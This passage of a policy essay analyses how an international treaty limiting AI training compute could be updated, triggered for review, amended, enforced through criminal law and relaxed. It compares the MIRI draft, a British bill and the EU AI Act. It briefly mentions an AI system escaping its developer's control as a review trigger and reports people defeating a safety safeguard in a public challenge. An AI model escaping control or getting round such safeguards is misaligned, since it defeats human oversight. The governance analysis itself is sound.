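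Scientists can probably keep up with a six-monthly schedule. The International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts write for some 30 governments, first appeared in full in January 2025. Writing had ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced striking results from its o3 model before publication, so the chair had to add a note. Two short updates followed in October and November 2025, and a second full report in February 2026. The full assessment took about a year, but the updates came out within six weeks of each other. The updates mostly summarised published evidence, whereas an oversight body would also have to run its own tests, so a few months is a more realistic target for advice on a new limit.

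### Events that should trigger a review

Progress does not always come steadily. Another advance as large as the transformer's 7.2-fold saving would use up most of a tenfold margin at once, and at g = 3 the rest would last less than four months. A treaty should therefore also list events that oblige the oversight body to reopen the rules, such as these:

- A reference model trained at the limit matches one that would have taken five times as much computation when the limit was last set.
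- A permitted model shows a skill that the treaty lists as dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks without help.
- Inspectors find an unfamiliar training method in the code for a declared run, which suggests that somebody has been doing forbidden research.
- The chips missing from the register could together reach the limit before the next inspection.
- A country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to train at the limit.
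- An AI system causes serious damage or escapes its developer's control.

The British draft has one trigger of this kind. The Home Secretary must review the national plans for dealing with a dangerous system as soon as reasonably practicable after any event that materially affects their assumptions. But the Home Secretary also decides whether an event qualifies, and a government embarrassed by an event has a reason to decide that it doesn't. A treaty should therefore use measurable triggers where it can. It should also let several people start a review, including the head of the technical staff and any small group of member states. The EU AI Act gives a panel of independent scientists the right to alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

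A trigger should start a review with a short deadline, perhaps 14 days, but leave the outcome open, because some alarms will be false. If each of the six triggers above had a 10% chance of a false alarm in any year, and the alarms were independent, there would be a 47% chance of at least one needless review that year. That is tolerable if a review takes a few dozen experts two weeks, but would be much less tolerable if every alarm automatically shut down training.

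*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield and colleagues, 2025) proposes a conditional pause. Developers could train models above a threshold but would have to accept audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could halt the work if its risks became unacceptable. This would interfere less with useful research than a ban would. But someone has to define "unacceptable". As an example of a quantitative limit, the Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the proposal, gives an American nuclear safety goal of keeping the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data for losing control of a superintelligence, so the institutes might not agree on a limit in time.

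Incidents can get legislators' attention. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. Within days, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), two members of Congress had a bill ready that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. But passing a bill takes much longer than writing one. If a treaty had already given someone the power to order a slowdown or shutdown, no one would have to create that power during an emergency.

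### Limits that tighten by default

Under the MIRI draft, the training threshold stays the same if the Executive Council can't agree. At g = 3, a two-year deadlock would in effect loosen it ninefold. A government that wants more capable AI could therefore get it by refusing to agree to a lower limit.

The treaty could reverse this by lowering the limit on a fixed schedule unless members vote to keep it where it is. None of the AI drafts has such a rule, but the Montreal Protocol included dated cuts. If the AI limit started at 10^24 FLOP and halved every eight months, in line with Ho and colleagues' estimate of past progress, it would be 4.4 × 10^22 after three years. If g were 3, the most capable legal model would then be equivalent to one trained with about 1.2 times the original limit, so the schedule would have nearly kept up with progress. If g were 10, the limit would in effect still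 have loosened 44-fold, and the oversight body would need to cut it further.

A research ban that works is a more awkward case. If g fell to 1.2, the same schedule would make the limit 13 times stricter than its drafters intended. Researchers would lose harmless projects for no benefit, and some governments might leave. Members should therefore be able to freeze the schedule if tests show that progress has slowed, perhaps by a two-thirds vote that includes both the United States and China. Either country could then block a freeze, but a government that wanted more capable AI would have to support its case with evidence.

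Small steps would also reduce the temptation to rush. If developers know that the limit will fall by two thirds next January, they have a strong reason to finish a large run in December. A cut of about 9% a month adds up to the same reduction over a year but gives them little reason to hurry. Because the schedule would be public, everyone could also look up next year's limit, which is important when exceeding it is a crime.

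### Who could change the rules

The power to change a ban ranges from giving advice to amending the treaty. The drafts and the EU AI Act divide it up differently:

| Power | MIRI draft | British draft bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Technical Body's tests; suggestions from any member | Home Secretary must consider the best scientific evidence | Scientific panel can alert the Commission |
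| Binding technical change | Technical Body, subject to a veto by any Executive Council member | Home Secretary, by regulation | Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
| Emergency order | Director-General can change limits for 30 days; Technical Body can pause training runs | Home Secretary, for up to six months at a time | Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |
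| Amendment | Executive Council, by consensus | Act of Parliament | New EU legislation |

The MIRI draft is the fastest to amend on paper, because its Executive Council starts with only two members. An amendment takes effect for every member country as soon as both agree, without ratification. The other members receive the proposal and an explanation, and can make suggestions, which the Council can ignore. A country could therefore be bound by rules it never voted for, and to leave, it would have to give 12 months' notice and lose all its larger clusters. The ozone treaty's double majority would give other states more say but take longer.

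However, speed depends on the United States and China agreeing. Either can veto the Technical Body's decisions, and either can let an emergency change lapse after 30 days by withholding approval. Suppose the Director-General cut the training threshold because a new method from a Chinese or American company had made a permitted model dangerous. That company's government would have commercial and military reasons to let the old threshold return. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could then make the same change again.

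One remedy would be to keep an emergency cut in force until every Council member votes to cancel it. That would probably give an international official more power over the American and Chinese AI industries than either government would accept. A more plausible remedy is to extend the 30 days to six months, with a scientific assessment due after three months. The Technical Body could also use its power to pause a single training run or a class of runs without a time limit. Council members could still veto the pause, but they would have less reason to because it would affect fewer companies.

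The oversight body could also come under the influence of those it oversees. The Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them. Appointment and recall both need consensus, so neither country could dismiss a Director-General alone, but either could block a second term. A Director-General hoping for reappointment might hesitate to tighten a limit that one of the countries disliked. A single term of six or seven years would remove that pressure. Council members could also gain influence through funding, since only they pay for the regular budget.

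Companies could influence the body too, because most people who understand frontier training have worked for a frontier developer or want to. The body's staff might favour keeping the ban, since their jobs depend on it. Publishing the evidence for each decision, with secrets removed, would help outsiders notice either kind of bias.

A committee of British MPs proposed dividing these jobs, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would have the power to pause training or block a release. Scholefield and colleagues would instead let safety institutes both judge the risk and order the pause. That would save time, but the British institute currently depends on companies'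 voluntary cooperation, and companies might cooperate less if it could shut down their projects. The MPs' division seems better for routine changes. In an emergency, the technical staff should be able to order a pause first, and ministers should then confirm or cancel it.

Even a narrow emergency power can be hard to get through a legislature. Sobel and ten or so other MPs backed an amendment that would let the British government switch off data centres or AI systems in a catastrophe. Operators would have had to install equipment to make this possible and run regular drills, and could have challenged an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has since rejected the idea of a kill switch. The right to go to court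 is a sensible safeguard, provided the system stays off until the judge has decided.

### Changing a criminal law at short notice

Governments cannot normally punish people for something that was legal when they did it. The European Convention on Human Rights, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the US Constitution all forbid this. A criminal law must also be clear enough for people to work out what it prohibits. A limit that changes every six months, or overnight in an emergency, could easily conflict with both principles.

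Suppose a company starts a 60-day training run that will use 8 × 10^23 FLOP, below the limit of 10^24. On day 30, when the run has used 4 × 10^23 FLOP, the oversight body lowers the limit to 3 × 10^23. It would be retroactive to prosecute the company for those 30 days, but not for continuing after it had received notice and had time to stop. The British draft is compatible with this approach because it treats a continuing offence as a new offence each day.

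Emergency orders avoid most of the difficulty if they name the person who must obey. Under the British draft, the Home Secretary could direct a developer to stop an activity if a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no law. Ignoring the direction would be an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. The developer would not have to guess what the law required, because the direction would be in writing and include the reasons for it.

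A new limit that applies to every developer needs public notice. American drug law offers a precedent by letting the attorney general ban a new drug temporarily after 30 days' notice, without the usual full inquiry. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 1991. In AI, however, a developer with 1,000 H100s could complete a training run at MIRI's present limit within 30 days. The regulator could prevent this by refusing to approve new runs above the proposed limit from the day it was announced. Runs already under way could pause without penalty until the regulator decided whether they could finish.

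The MIRI draft also has a whitelist of training methods. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on the list, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing before it began. A new training method would be forbidden until the Technical Body approved it, whereas a new drug compound is often legal until a government lists it. The ban would therefore cover new methods without an update, and developers could look up what is allowed. Harmless new methods would also have to wait, so the body should have a deadline for deciding on each application.

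In their draft, Scher and colleagues would assume that any unauthorised development above the limits aims to create superintelligence. That may be acceptable in a dispute between governments, but a criminal court would probably expect prosecutors to prove the defendant's intent. National laws could avoid this problem by making it an offence to knowingly exceed the limits, whatever the purpose.

The British draft lets ministers add to the list of precursor skills, which would widen an offence that carries a life sentence, but only if both Houses of Parliament approve. The draft seems intended to require the same vote for new precursor accelerants, which are research goals such as automating AI development. But the relevant clause mistakenly refers to itself, so a literal reading would let a new accelerant take effect unless Parliament objected. Another misnumbered reference attaches the fine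 for neglecting precautions to the minister's duty to review them, instead of to the offence. These mistakes are easy to correct, and the bill before Parliament may already have corrected them. But ministers will update the law frequently, so similar mistakes are likely, and defence lawyers will look for them.

### Relaxing the limits

Most proposals treat a ban as temporary, so they need a way to relax it. Earlier treaties provide little help. Finke examined eight arms control and environmental agreements and found none that set conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly have expiry dates or rules for countries that want to leave.

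Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training. The criteria are how well a condition tracks whether the danger has passed (accuracy), how easily governments can agree that someone has met it (verifiability), how much freedom it leaves each state (sovereignty), and its record in other treaties (precedent).

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
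| No condition; all members must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress in safety is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to write as a test. Finke describes a closed experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. In a later public challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the closed test would have relaxed its limit because of a safeguard that then failed in public testing.

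The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems too high. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious users. If incidents fell to zero under a ban, that would show that people had learned to manage the permitted models, which is only weak evidence about much stronger ones. Finke adds that someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause incidents on purpose.

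Sanders and Casar propose a pause that would end once a federal department is working and has rules in place. That condition is easy to verify, but a department can have staff, offices and a rulebook without being able to tell whether a model is safe. Their proposed ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent.

Miotti and Wasil set a more demanding condition. The international agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. But the agency would also research powerful AI itself, so its scientists would be judging their own work. A separate panel, including some people who expect the project to fail, should decide whether the evidence is compelling.

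Finke recommends a treaty that lasts five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Governments may be readier to sign something temporary, but members who can't agree on conditions may not agree on an extension either, so any member who wanted the treaty to end could refuse to agree. It would be safer to keep the last agreed limits in force for the extra two years unless most members voted to end them. The limits would also need updating in the meantime, because at g = 3 a fixed threshold would loosen 243-fold over five years and nearly 2,200-fold over seven.

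Algorithmic progress also makes any deliberate relaxation larger than it looks. Suppose the oversight body doubled the limit every six months for three and a half years, with tests between steps. The legal limit would rise 128-fold. At g = 3, better methods would multiply that by another 47, which together would be equivalent to raising the limit about 6,000-fold. If the body has been lowering the limit to keep up with progress, the mildest way to relax it is to pause the reductions and check the test results.

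The MIRI draft also lets the Technical Body make exceptions for particular uses, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. These exceptions can include training runs above the limit. They would let useful work go ahead while the general limit stayed in place, but developers would have a reason to describe other projects as medical.

In several of these texts, relaxing a limit is harder than tightening it. This is reasonable as long as someone can still relax it, because a veto on loosening, unlike a veto on tightening, does not let capability grow. Under the British draft, the Home Secretary could add a computing supplier to the register by written notice but would need a vote in Parliament to remove one. The MIRI draft requires consensus on the Executive Council for any lasting change that its members dispute, which protects the limits against short-term pressure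 to weaken them.

Relaxing a ban could complicate the prosecution of earlier violations. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights entitles offenders to a lighter penalty if the law introduces one after the offence, but it is less clear whether this helps someone who exceeded a limit that regulators later raised. A developer might break the rules hoping that the limit would rise before the trial, so national laws should specify that the limit on the day of the training run applies.

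A country that can't get the rules relaxed may decide to leave. Finke would allow withdrawal on four months' notice after extraordinary events, because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is four months. If a country outside the treaty began building one, members could leave in time to keep ahead of it. This notice period is shorter than most, and would fall at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

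Scher and colleagues want a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and to give up or disable its larger clusters and chip-making equipment during that time. They concede that this would be hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. The requirement might work for a small country that relied on imported chips. If the United States or China gave notice, the other would have to assume that its rival might start training the next day, so it would probably begin preparing to do the same long before the 12 months were up.
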